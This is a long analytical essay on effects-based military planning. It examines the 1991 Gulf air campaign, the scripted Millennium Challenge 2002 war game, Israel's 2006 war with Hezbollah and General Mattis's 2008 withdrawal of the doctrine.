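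The planners nevertheless forecast some human decisions well. They expected Iraqi missile crews around Baghdad to react to decoy drones on the first night, exposing their radars to radar-homing missiles. They also thought that the Iraqi air force might not seriously contest control of the air. Weeks of bombing broke the will of many front-line soldiers in Kuwait, who were waiting to surrender when the ground offensive reached them. This behavioural effect came largely from heavy, repeated attacks on armies, an approach that EBO's advocates often contrasted with their own.

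The planners wanted Iraq not to use its chemical weapons, and it never did, although most of the weapons survived the bombing. The analysts thought it plausible that the coalition's own nuclear and chemical capabilities had deterred Saddam, but they could not be certain.

### Targets that moved

The bombing also failed against some physical targets. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq spread out, hid and duplicated its nuclear facilities, and pursued three separate methods of producing material for a bomb. During the 1991 war, Iraqi staff removed equipment from known sites and took reactor fuel to pits in farmland a few miles away, so the coalition's bombs often hit nearly empty buildings. By mid-1992, United Nations inspectors had found and destroyed more of the nuclear and missile programmes than the air campaign had.

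The Scuds were just as hard to find. The planners hoped to eliminate most of them by bombing their fixed launch sites in the first hours, but Iraq fired only from mobile launchers, many of which had gone into hiding months earlier. Earlier Iraqi practice and Soviet exercises had suggested that crews would take long enough to set up for aircraft to find them. But the Iraqis cut the set-up time, avoided radio signals that might give them away, and put out decoys. United Nations inspectors on the ground could not tell some of the decoys from real launchers beyond 25 yards.

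As in Laos, aircrews reported far more success than anyone could later confirm. They claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile Scud launchers, but analysts thought Iraq had started the war with perhaps thirty-odd and knew that 19 had survived. The analysts found no indisputable proof that aircraft alone had destroyed any. The hunt may still have reduced launches. Iraq fired 33 of the 88 Scuds it launched in the first week, and the rate over the rest of the war was less than a third as high, although launches picked up again in the fifth week.

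The distinction between physical systems and human decisions therefore explains only part of the results. The U.S. Air Force analysts found that the bombing was less effective against more elusive and adaptable targets. On that scale, the nuclear equipment and mobile launchers were close to the leadership, although they were machines, and the power grid was at the other end. Davis's distinction between open and closed systems does not fully explain the results either. Sanctions and isolation had largely cut Iraq off from outside help, but it could still move what it already had.

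The analysts also concluded that unless strategic bombing wrecks a whole country's industry, it usually succeeds quickly or not at all, because repeated attacks give the enemy time to respond. This supports Deptula's case for speed, but speed can only outrun the enemy's adaptation if the attacker knows at the start where the important targets are. Before the bombing began, Iraq had already dispersed much of what the coalition most wanted to destroy.

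### Was the theory tested?

Many airmen thought the war had proved them right. In March 1991, General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, said he was privately convinced that air power had defeated a field army for the first time in history. Deptula, who went on defending EBO after Joint Forces Command dropped it, emphasised how few sorties the method needed. F-117s flew less than 2 per cent of combat sorties but attacked 43 per cent of the targets on the master list.

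The campaign influenced what the United States bought and how it fought. The GAO, Congress's investigative office, reported that the Defense Department cited stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in a post-war review that shaped its purchases. According to the foreword to Richard Davis's *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, Air Force planners used the campaign as a template for later ones in Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan.

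But the coalition's victory is weak evidence for the five rings. Only about 15 per cent of its air-to-surface strikes went to the eight categories the planners derived from them. Most of the rest hit Iraqi forces, above all the army. The war also took place in open desert, against an isolated country whose air force barely fought. The U.S. Air Force analysts called these conditions close to the best anyone could reasonably hope for in a future war.

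The coalition also did not have to choose its targets very carefully. It dropped about 220,000 bombs, of which a little over 9,000 were laser-guided. In a separate evaluation, the GAO calculated that the coalition delivered an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it successfully destroyed, and rejected claims that one bomb per target had been enough. Deptula himself wrote that the coalition was fortunate to have had overwhelming air forces. According to a theory of key nodes, hitting a few well-chosen points has the same effect as hitting many, but an air force with enough bombs to hit many never learns whether a few would have been enough. The coalition struck about 18 power plants, for instance, but intelligence analysts suggested afterwards that hitting as few as three major ones at the same time would probably have shut down the grid.

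The air-defence centres were a better test, because F-117s were scarce and the planners had to decide what they could leave standing. They chose well, and the coalition's other aircraft got through. This result supports a narrower claim than Warden's, that planners who understand how a fixed installation works can disable it with much less force than it would take to destroy it. An essay in the online defence publication War on the Rocks argues that the Air Force drew too broad a lesson and neglected long campaigns against supply lines in the hope of a single decisive blow.

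Deptula acknowledged that intelligence about an enemy is never complete and that any enemy may react unexpectedly. He concluded that a parallel campaign might need more than one round of attacks and take longer than planned. Davis expected opponents to make larger changes, by fighting from cities, forests and mountains and by dispersing their supplies and command posts. Iraq had already begun to prepare. In August 1991, its former chief nuclear scientist, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, told the United Nations inspector David Kay that the Iraqis had just completed their own strategic bombing survey, to work out how to rebuild their industry to better survive the next attack.

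## The Millennium Challenge war game, 2002

The coalition had so many advantages over Iraq in 1991 that its victory was a poor test of effects-based planning. In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command set out to test the method in a three-week war game called Millennium Challenge. The game, which cost about $250 million, set a Blue force representing the United States in 2007 against a Red force with its own commander. Red's first major attack sank much of Blue's fleet. The organisers then restored most of the ships and took control of Red's decisions, and Blue won.

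### The design

Congress ordered the exercise and required it to include both real and simulated troops. About 13,500 people took part, at nine live-force sites and 17 simulation sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists EBO and ONA, the command's database on the enemy, among the main concepts under assessment. It also lists the standing joint force headquarters, a permanent team of planners that a commander could borrow in a crisis.

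Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officers involved. It puts Blue at 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and Red at 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. A control cell under Gary Luck, a retired Army general, ruled on the results of attacks and could intervene to keep the exercise on schedule.

General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper partly because he thought him devious, and announced beforehand that Red could win. Van Riper had reason to want that promise, because in a game the year before, controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that this earlier game had corroborated EBO. Van Riper was not a neutral witness either. *The Assault on EBO* (Air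 & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) describes him as the leader of the opposition to EBO since the 1990s.

Red was an invented Middle Eastern country with a weak government. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled more than half the country, occupied disputed islands, had chemical weapons and sheltered several terrorist groups. Blue wanted to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate the chemical weapons and end Red's attempt to dominate the region.

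### What Blue's model said about Red

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, explained the exercise at a Pentagon briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Cash said Blue's staff was supposed to use the ONA to anticipate Red's moves.

The database contained a strong clue to Red's first move. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) quotes an assessment that Blue's analysts wrote before the game started. The analysts had noticed groups of Red aircraft flying over water, and thought the flights were consistent with practice for a nearly simultaneous strike on an important American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons. They also noted that the flights were becoming less frequent.

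The database also described how Red's commander communicated. Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and relied on officers who knew his intentions well enough to act without further instructions. Control towers used flashing lights to direct aircraft preparing to take off. Yet the control cell's intelligence staff used a model that included the right kind of equipment but was wrong about how people would respond to losing it. The model assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain communications nodes, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could listen to. The staff dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on Red's methods.

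### Red strikes first

Van Riper gave several reasons for attacking first. The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, and Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Blue had also ignored two attempts to open talks. Its ships were already in the Gulf because the controllers had not let Red lay mines or fire on them as they arrived. On 26 July, Red rehearsed its air attack over land with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. When a second group of Blue amphibious ships moved through the straits the next morning, Van Riper decided to strike.

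Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives headed for the fleet. According to Zenko, the attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, in perhaps ten minutes.

Van Riper writes that a retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage ship by ship and counted several major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers officially ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they reached this number by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

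Kernan argued that the simulation had exposed the fleet unfairly. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to match. This put the simulated fleet within sight of the shore, when the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because those defences kept attacking civilian aircraft and ships.

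Van Riper's naval expert checked the effect of one fault, which had prevented Blue's defences from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by those missiles, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses. But he did not correct for the fleet's position or for the defences the organisers had switched off, so the losses are weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

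They are better evidence about Blue's planning. Cash said that the organisers knew the attack was coming and watched Blue's staff fail to anticipate it. Bell had sensed the danger, apparently through conversations with other commanders, but his staff's analysis did not support him. Errors in the simulated missile defences do not explain why the staff failed to see the attack coming.

### Red under instruction

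Kernan had troops waiting at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at Fort Irwin for a live assault on Red's territory, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. The simulated fleet had been sunk and could not support the assault, so Kernan ordered the controllers to refloat it. He told Zenko that he had little choice. Bell's staff then applied what it had learned and fended off Red's later attacks.

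After restoring the ships, the controllers dictated some of Red's moves. On 29 July, the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One instruction was to switch on Red's air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy the sites. If Blue failed, the controllers would switch off the remaining defences. According to Zenko, they also forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down as commander.

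Van Riper recorded other interventions, some of them from before he stepped down.

| Date | Red's position | Controllers' decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Wanted terrorists to shoot down a transport aircraft | Refused | The computer processing Blue's deployment could not accommodate the change |
| 29 July | Wanted to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused | It did not fit the character they had created for Red's commander |
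| 1 August | Asked again to use chemical weapons | Refused | Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy |
| 5 August | Held four disputed islands | Scripted a surrender on two | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5–9 August | Had hidden its commander | Scripted his location each day | Blue could not find him, and the script required his death |

Accounts differ on the night-time rules. Zenko writes that neither side could start an attack at night, but Van Riper reproduces a control message of 29 July that barred Red from starting ground combat and allowed Blue to start it. Zenko quotes the command's final report as acknowledging that rule changes might have given Blue an advantage.

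Some participants presented Blue's later successes as evidence that new weapons worked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general in charge of the air and space forces credited stealth aircraft with breaking open Red's air defences. Because of the orders given to the radar crews, that result is weak evidence of how the aircraft would fare against crews trying to survive.

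### The organisers' defence

Kernan said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. The organisers had only about 17 days to examine many concepts. They wanted to know whether commanders could share information, plan on the move and coordinate forces across the country, and they could not learn this if the exercise ended in its first week. In a real war, Blue would have waited for poison gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the alternative training grounds for this.

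This is a good reason to restore the fleet, and some of the limits on Red are defensible on the same grounds. The objection that Van Riper was out of character is weaker. Cash said the organisers had put considerable effort into the rogue general's character, and that some of Van Riper's choices made no sense for it. Van Riper replied that the character he received was plainly willing to use chemical weapons against an invasion. Cash's directorate had also developed the concepts and designed the experiment, so it could rule out behaviour that its own model had failed to predict.

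Kernan insisted in September 2002 that nobody had decided the outcome in advance. The final report, which the command released years later, supports Van Riper on the later stages. According to Zenko, it says the controllers eventually constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. But the report was much milder about the initial disaster, calling the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful", according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

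### What Blue's victory could prove

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Blue's model of Red is good enough to plan with. Suppose also that, against a free opponent, Blue wins 80 per cent of games if the model is good and 30 per cent if it is bad. A Blue victory should raise the observer's confidence in the model to about 73 per cent, and a defeat should lower it to about 22 per cent. But if the controllers guarantee a Blue victory, Blue wins whether the model is good or bad, so the observer's confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

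A partly scripted game can have the same problem. If controllers forbid only the moves that the model omits, Red can still fight hard, and some engagements may be close. But the main danger of planning from a simplified model is that Blue could lose the war because of what the model omits, and the game can no longer test for that. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) described a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the umpires cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle.

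Millennium Challenge did produce evidence on matters that depended less on Red's freedom to act. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the command's presentations of the results. It was impressed that a small group of specialists had quickly turned an Army headquarters into one that could direct forces from all the services. It also praised the shared communications and the linking of more than 50 simulations. The panel saw substance in EBO but was not convinced that the exercise had revealed much about how to carry it out. It also had trouble working out what ONA was.

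A valid test of ONA would have separated Red's free play from the live landings. Kernan said he would prefer to test many concepts in simulation, where controllers can stop, reset and try again. The controllers could have moved the fleet back over the horizon, repaired its simulated defences and let Van Riper attack a second time. That would have helped to show how much of the disaster came from faults in the simulation and how much from Blue's planning.

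Blue's analysts would also have needed to record their predictions before Red moved, so independent judges could score them. A second staff planning without ONA would have provided a comparison, since good officers might win despite a bad database. One free-play game would not have been enough, because the result could depend on the skill of a single Red commander. The Defense Science Board recommended smaller and more frequent experiments, with aggressive and competent red teams challenging each concept throughout its development. It also wanted the command to separate what happened in an experiment from its own interpretation.

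### The command's verdict on ONA

At the September briefing, a reporter asked what the command had learned about its concepts from losing the fleet. Cash answered that ONA had "obviously" failed. He blamed the difficulty of combining intelligence from separate agencies, and admitted that the organisers had oversold ONA as a source of complete knowledge. Kernan still thought ONA was a great idea, but said people had assembled it by hand and that the analytical tools it needed did not yet exist. He put forward the standing headquarters and a group for coordinating with civilian agencies, and held back EBO and ONA for more work.

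Cash nevertheless credited ONA with one success, helping to persuade Blue's commander to go after a few key individuals instead of launching a much larger conventional attack. Van Riper describes what appears to be the same operation, a special forces raid on a terrorist group called Black Star. By his account, the control cell gave Blue the information for the raid, and staff later worked backwards to connect it to the ONA database.

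Both officers also described a strike on a chemical weapons site that would have caused terrible civilian casualties, and Cash asked why ONA had not warned Blue. Van Riper said that when Blue bombed a chemical site on 5 August, the controllers ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and harmed nobody.

In findings published on 30 October and quoted in the blog post *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), the command said that ONA and EBO needed refinement, but that EBO could become the centrepiece of future doctrine. Better tools for combining intelligence might have helped, but Blue's analysts had already recorded Red's practice flights and use of couriers, and Blue's staff had failed to act on either. The command kept developing ONA, and two years later it published the pamphlet that used the Straits of Hondo to teach officers the method.

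## Lebanon in 2006 and the withdrawal of the doctrine in 2008

While Joint Forces Command was still refining EBO, Israel went to war with a doctrine that borrowed from it. On 12 July 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese Shiite movement backed by Iran and Syria, crossed into northern Israel, killed three soldiers and captured two. Israel bombed Lebanon for 34 days and sent in ground troops, but Hezbollah was still firing rockets into Israel when a ceasefire began on 14 August. On 14 August 2008, General James Mattis, the head of Joint Forces Command, withdrew EBO and used this war as his main example of its faults.

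### The Israeli doctrine

In April 2006, Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the first air force officer to command the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), signed a new doctrine about 170 pages long. It combined EBO with an Israeli method called Systemic Operational Design (SOD), as the US Army historian Matthews explains in *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008). Israeli supporters of EBO believed that precise air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilise an enemy, so Israel would need few or no ground troops.

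Ron Tira, a former fighter pilot who planned air campaigns as a reservist, told Matthews that the people who wrote the doctrine cared less about killing the enemy than about what each side believed. They wanted to create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a "cognitive perception of defeat" among their opponents. They saw little use for ground formations larger than a brigade. Each brigadier general would take charge of one effect, with whatever brigades, aircraft and special forces it needed.

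SOD came from a research institute that the IDF set up in the mid-1990s, with Brigadier General Shimon Naveh as its leading thinker. It is a way of thinking about a campaign before anyone writes a plan. *Systemic Operational Design* (Przybyło, 2023) describes it as seven linked discussions. A small team first works out what the government wants and where the boundaries of the problem lie. It then discusses how the enemy reasons, whether its own command structure suits the task, and what its supplies allow. Finally, it outlines an operation, the effects that would exploit tensions within the enemy's system, and the actions that would produce them. The team can return to any earlier discussion as it learns more.

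In theory, SOD took adaptation more seriously than EBO did. Vego (2009), in *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design*, dismisses both as pseudoscience, but notes that SOD's supporters saw the enemy as an open system that would keep changing, and expected to revise their understanding of it repeatedly. They also used no measures of effectiveness, so it was unclear how a team would know that its understanding was out of date.

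SOD was also hard to use. Officers at a US Army school tried it on two campaigns from the Second World War. They found that it helped the design team learn, but that the planners who received the design had trouble turning it into a plan. Naveh took much of his vocabulary from French philosophy and architecture, and said the method was not meant for "ordinary mortals". According to Przybyło, Naveh's institute taught it to only 105 officers, about half of whom were still serving in 2006.

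Accounts differ on how much of SOD remained by the time of the war. Naveh said it was the core of the new doctrine, although he thought Halutz had not understood it. Vego reports a rival claim that Israel's commanders had rejected SOD in early 2006 in favour of EBO and SoSA, and had shelved the SOD-based plans. Przybyło writes that Naveh's institute closed in 2005, after a critical state audit, while Vego writes that its founders were in charge until the spring of 2006. Both views of SOD's role may be partly right, since the IDF could have kept its vocabulary while losing the people who could explain it.

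### What the bombing was meant to achieve

The IDF already had one plan for an air campaign of 48 to 72 hours against Hezbollah and another for a ground invasion to drive Hezbollah north of the Litani River in southern Lebanon. Tira said the IDF had intended to call up its reserves as the bombing started, so that the government could then either stop or invade. Halutz chose the air campaign alone.

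He proposed to strike Hezbollah's weapons and leaders along with symbolic Lebanese targets. The plan relied on a causal chain in which the strikes would disable Hezbollah as a military organisation and put pressure on the Lebanese government, and Hezbollah would then leave the south and disarm. Naveh later said that nobody had really believed the Lebanese government could put pressure on Hezbollah. If he was right, the planners doubted one of the links in the chain before the bombing began.

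The cabinet's objectives were broader still. Arkin (2007) lists them in *Divine Victory for Whom?* as the return of the two soldiers, a new order in Lebanon, a stronger Israeli deterrent, and the crushing of Hezbollah. He points out that the first three were at least as much political as military, and that "crushing" could mean anything from weakening Hezbollah to annihilating it.

### An enemy without key nodes

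Hezbollah had spent six years preparing for this kind of attack. Israel had occupied part of southern Lebanon until 2000. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, concluded from its withdrawal that Israeli society could no longer bear casualties, so Hezbollah expected Israel to rely on aircraft and artillery. By 2006, Iran and Syria had supplied it with 12,000 to 13,000 rockets and missiles, including a large stock of short-range Katyushas, which its fighters hid in villages, open country and bunkers.

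The firing drill gave aircraft very little to aim at. When lookouts saw no Israeli aircraft, one group set up a launcher and left. A second group brought the rocket and left, and a third prepared it for firing, often by timer or remote control. The crews tried to finish in less than 28 seconds, and many of them travelled by bicycle.

Hezbollah also worked to mislead Israel about its defences. Its engineers dug decoy bunkers in view of Israeli drones and built the real ones in secret. It also reportedly turned some of Israel's agents in Lebanon and used them to send back false locations. According to one account that Matthews relies on, Hezbollah had nearly 600 weapons and ammunition bunkers south of the Litani. Each unit had access to only three, so a captured fighter could reveal very little.

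Tira also described how Hezbollah had organised itself into autonomous cells that had little to do with one another, and had eliminated any asset whose loss would be critical. In SoSA's terms, it had cut the links between its nodes, so that no node was key. A strike on a headquarters stops a rocket crew from firing only if the crew depends on orders from it. Hezbollah's commanders may have kept tighter control of the rocket units than of the infantry, so the separation was probably incomplete.

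The war tested this directly. *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered* (Lambeth, 2012) reports that Israeli aircraft destroyed nearly all of Hezbollah's command centre in southern Beirut. But Israel did not stop Hezbollah's daily rocket fire at any point in the 34 days.

### Thirty-four days

In the first wave of strikes, Israeli aircraft attacked 17 Hezbollah command posts and bases and three bridges. That night, air and naval forces hit another 40 targets. The air force also destroyed 54 launchers for the long-range Zelzal rocket, and Halutz reportedly told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that Israel had won the war. Lambeth writes that the attack on the launchers, which the air force had planned and practised, destroyed most of Hezbollah's long- and medium-range rockets. Nasrallah later claimed that Hezbollah had moved the launchers beforehand.

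The short-range rockets were much harder to stop. Hezbollah fired about 60 rockets in the first 24 hours and 3,790 by the end of the war, an average of about 111 a day. In all, 901 rockets hit towns and cities, and the rocket fire killed 42 Israeli civilians. On 14 July, Israeli intelligence warned that bombing and small raids would bring diminishing returns within days, and would neither free the soldiers nor cut rocket fire below 100 rockets a day. This forecast was almost exactly right. Before the war, the air force had also said that it could not operate effectively against Katyushas.

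Within ten days, the air force had used most of its precision munitions, and Israel asked the United States for an emergency resupply. From 17 July, Halutz also allowed ground raids, but he did not intend them to capture the launching areas. He ordered the northern commander, Udi Adam, to take the town of Bint Jbeil because Nasrallah had given his victory speech there in 2000, and capturing it would create a "spectacle of victory". Adam objected to sending one battalion into a town whose old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses. Nine Israeli soldiers died in the attack, and the IDF never fully secured the town.

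By 5 August, about 10,000 Israeli soldiers were in Lebanon, and none had advanced more than four miles. On 11 August, the United Nations Security Council approved a ceasefire resolution. Olmert's government, knowing the war had only days left, ordered its divisions north to the Litani. Senior officers later described this offensive as a "Battle of Awareness" against Hezbollah. On 12 August, Hezbollah's missiles hit 11 of 24 Israeli tanks as they tried to cross a valley, and none of the crews used their smoke screens. In the last hours before the ceasefire, Hezbollah fired another 250 rockets.

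As in Laos, the attackers had encouraging numbers. Arkin writes that Israel counted 70 to 80 per cent of the long-range launchers and half of the short-range ones as destroyed, half of the rockets as destroyed or fired, and more than 600 fighters as dead. He accepts these figures but thinks Israel failed to weigh the military gain against the human and political harm. The figures are also little help in judging how long Hezbollah could have continued. By Israel's count, it still had 6,000 of its 12,000 rockets, enough for more than seven weeks at the rate it was firing.

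### Mattis's nine charges

In his guidance of August 2008, Mattis told his staff to stop using, sponsoring or exporting EBO, ONA and SoSA. He did not address NATO's version, which he said differed from the American one. He listed nine criticisms of EBO, attributing them to the US Army, the Marine Corps and other observers. They fall into three groups.

| Subject | Charges |
|---|---|
| Prediction | EBO assumes that war is more predictable than it can be. It cannot correctly anticipate how complex systems such as leaderships and societies will react. |
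| Knowledge of the enemy | It requires more knowledge than anyone can obtain. It discounts human factors such as passion, imagination and willpower. |
| Organisation | It is too prescriptive and overengineered. It centralises control and leads headquarters to micromanage. Staffs lead it instead of commanders. It fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction. Its terminology is confusing. |

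Five of the nine charges concern how a headquarters works. A staff could answer all five by writing short orders in plain language and leaving more decisions to subordinates, without correcting its model of the enemy. A staff with an excellent model could also lose a battle because nobody understood its orders.

Better intelligence can sometimes supply missing facts, but it doesn't correct a model that cannot represent willpower.

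Mattis's most sweeping claim was that every operating environment has an infinite number of variables, so nobody can accurately predict the outcome of an action. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that effects-based methods work on closed systems such as power grids, where engineers predict outcomes quite well. He also credited EBO with making planners think harder about the consequences of their actions and look beyond simple counts of damage.

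His other examples of closed systems were railways and road networks. But the Ho Chi Minh Trail was a road network, and North Vietnam extended it for years under heavy bombing, so a planner cannot tell whether a system is closed from the type of target alone.

Mattis wanted commanders to state a clear purpose and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. This reduces the need for long causal chains, but commanders still have to predict the effects of their orders. A commander who orders a battalion to take a hill has to believe that holding it will help achieve the war's goal.

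He also admitted that his own command had rushed some concepts into use before history, experiments or operations had proved them. By then, EBO had remained influential for six years after the Millennium Challenge war game, in which Blue's staff failed to anticipate Red's attack.

### How well Lebanon supports the charges

Mattis wrote that post-war studies had found that overreliance on EBO was one of the main reasons for Israel's defeat. He cited Matthews, an article by the Israeli scholar Avi Kober, and the report of the Winograd Commission, the Israeli government's inquiry into the war. Henriksen (2012), in *A Misapplied and Overextended Example*, checked the three studies and concluded that only one supported Mattis's claim.

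Matthews called the new doctrine a major factor in the IDF's poor performance, but he also gave almost equal weight to the state of the ground forces. After years of policing Palestinians, Israeli soldiers had lost many of the skills they needed against a well-armed enemy. One battalion commander thought reserve tank crews needed five days of refresher training every year, but most had barely completed that much in three years.

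Mattis also quoted Matthews's sources loosely. He cited a complaint that the EBO terminology was too complicated for the officers who had to use it. In Matthews, the complaint is Tira's and concerns the whole doctrine. Tira makes it just after listing unfamiliar terms such as "System Boundaries" and "Opposite System Rationale", which he compares to SOD. He did add that air force officers responsible for planning effects-based campaigns could not understand the document's definition of one, so EBO was partly to blame. But much of the confusion that Mattis attributed to EBO, an American idea, came from SOD, an Israeli one that its supporters had developed as an alternative.

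Kober gave nine reasons for Israel's poor performance. Israel was slow to realise that it was at war, and it was too sensitive to casualties. Policing had eroded the army's fighting standards. The IDF had adopted false concepts inspired by new technology, and it believed it could control territory without capturing it. Its logistics were too centralised and its generals performed poorly. The political leaders were hesitant and inexperienced, and the IDF dominated decisions on military matters. EBO fits under the false concepts and perhaps under the idea of controlling territory, but Henriksen found nothing in Kober's article that singled it out as a primary cause.

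The Winograd Commission put most of the blame on the people who took Israel to war. It found that Olmert had made up his mind hastily, without asking for a detailed military plan, and that the defence minister did not understand how to use force for political ends. Henriksen argues that when leaders have not decided what they want to achieve, the choice of military concept hardly matters. Giora Eiland, who had headed Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war, told him that EBO was not the problem. Eiland said the government decided to start attacking and work out later what to do next.

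This is a strong objection to Mattis's use of the war, but it does not clear the doctrine of blame. One of Henriksen's own witnesses, General Eyal Ben-Reuven, said Halutz had offered Olmert a way to fight from the air with few or no Israeli casualties, and that the politicians liked it very much. Halutz denied this. If Ben-Reuven was right, the doctrine helped cause the lack of strategy, because leaders who expect a quick victory with few casualties have less reason to think about what comes next. The commission also found that Halutz had not told ministers how unready the ground forces were, or that the IDF's own assessments suggested a ground operation would probably be necessary.

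Defenders of EBO can reply that Israel never really practised it. The method starts with a clearly stated effect, which the cabinet did not supply. Arkin adds that Israel seemed to ignore the idea that a few precise strikes can achieve more than heavy destruction, since its aircraft completely destroyed well over 100 high-rise buildings in southern Beirut. These are fair points about 2006, but if defenders blame every defeat on misuse, no war can count as evidence against the doctrine. Governments also often go to war with vague aims, and a doctrine that works only when the aims are clear is less useful than EBO's advocates promised.

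### The argument among the American services

Van Riper, who had commanded Red in Millennium Challenge, publicly supported Mattis's decision. Deptula and other airmen replied that Joint Forces Command had added ONA and SoSA to the simpler and sounder idea of choosing targets for the effect their loss would have. In their view, Mattis had blamed the original idea for faults that came from the additions.

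Mattis came close to agreeing with the airmen. He wrote that elements of the concepts had proved useful in the Air Force's targeting, and that others had misapplied them to operations beyond their original intent. But ambitious predictions about people predate ONA. Warden had put leadership at the centre of his five rings, and some planners in 1991 had hoped that blackouts would turn Iraqis against Saddam Hussein. The airmen's defence is convincing for attacks on power stations and air-defence centres, but much less so for attempts to change how a government or population behaves.

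Some airmen also suspected that the criticism reflected service rivalry. If air power could paralyse an enemy by itself, the Army and the Marine Corps would find it harder to justify their budgets, and Israel had cut spending on its reserve ground forces before the war. In his notes, Mattis, a Marine, traced the nine charges to an Army doctrine update of 2007 and a Marine Corps conference of 2005, so some of the criticism was older than the war he used to illustrate it. Henriksen considered Matthews's study, which the US Army published, slanted towards ground forces, but he himself taught at Norway's air force academy and published his rebuttal in a US Air Force journal.

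These affiliations are a good reason to check each side's evidence, as Henriksen did with Mattis's, but they do not show which side is right. Vego taught at the Naval War College and thought that both EBO and SOD had contributed to Israel's failure. Some of the strongest evidence against the bombing plan came from Israel's air force and intelligence service, neither of which had an obvious reason to promote a ground war.

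### What remained in doctrine

Mattis named two existing manuals, *Joint Operations* and *Joint Operation Planning*, as the authority on how the American services should use the word "effects". He thought they kept very little of the original EBO, and that what they kept was worth keeping. Planners would still study a society's history, culture, economy and politics, analyse nodes when choosing targets, and periodically assess whether an operation was progressing towards its objectives. Commanders would still use mission analysis to explain their intent.

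SoSA's categories also outlasted its method. In its operations manual of February 2008, the Army rejected what Mattis called the more mechanistic side of EBO, but told officers to study their surroundings under the same six headings, from politics to information, and added physical conditions and time. Under SoSA, the list had been the framework for a database that was supposed to show where to act. Officers now used it as a reminder of what to think about.

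### The model, the orders and the aims

Israel's bombing was already failing to stop the rockets by 14 July, three days before the first large ground raid. Clearer orders would not have helped a pilot find a Katyusha that a cyclist had delivered a few minutes earlier. This part of Israel's failure was due to the causal model, which assumed that Hezbollah depended on a few critical points and would stop fighting when it lost them.

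The failures in the ground war had more mixed causes. The decisions to raid and withdraw, and to attack Bint Jbeil as a symbol, followed from the same theory that Israel could make Hezbollah feel defeated. Other failures came from poor training and command. Tira reviewed one division's orders to its brigades and said they were impossible to understand. An official investigation found that the division's orders sometimes set no deadline or changed by the hour, and that one battalion had stayed in the same place for several days. The doctrine's vocabulary made these command problems worse, but it does not explain why tank crews failed to use their smoke screens.

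Some of Israel's aims were unachievable under any doctrine. Both captured soldiers were probably fatally wounded in the raid, so no plan could have brought them home alive. Lambeth, who blames the choice of strategy and defends the air force's performance, notes that six days into the war Olmert promised the soldiers' unconditional return and the removal of Hezbollah's forces from southern Lebanon. The IDF's headquarters had set its forces more modest goals. Some of the disappointment in Israel came from the gap between what Olmert promised and what he was willing to risk.

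The war may still have worked as a deterrent. Halutz told Henriksen that he had wanted to make Hezbollah think ten times before it challenged Israel again. Hezbollah had misjudged its opponent too, expecting a limited reprisal, and Nasrallah said after the war that he would not have ordered the capture if he had known what would follow. Lambeth concluded in 2012 that Israel's deterrent had held, and Hezbollah did not resume sustained fire until October 2023.

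United Nations troops and the anger of many Lebanese at the damage may also have helped keep the border quiet. Even if the bombing was the main reason, it worked by making Hezbollah afraid of more destruction, and the paralysis that the doctrine predicted never occurred. Henriksen adds that Israel's leaders had not clearly adopted deterrence as their strategy when the war began, and that afterwards they hardly agreed that it had been their strategy.

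It is also uncertain whether a better plan was available. Matthews thinks Israel might have broken Hezbollah by invading rapidly with several divisions and then systematically clearing the bunkers. Arkin sees no basis in history or logic for believing that a larger ground war would have been more decisive or less destructive. Israel had already spent 18 years in Lebanon after invading in 1982, and Hezbollah had grown up in response to that occupation.

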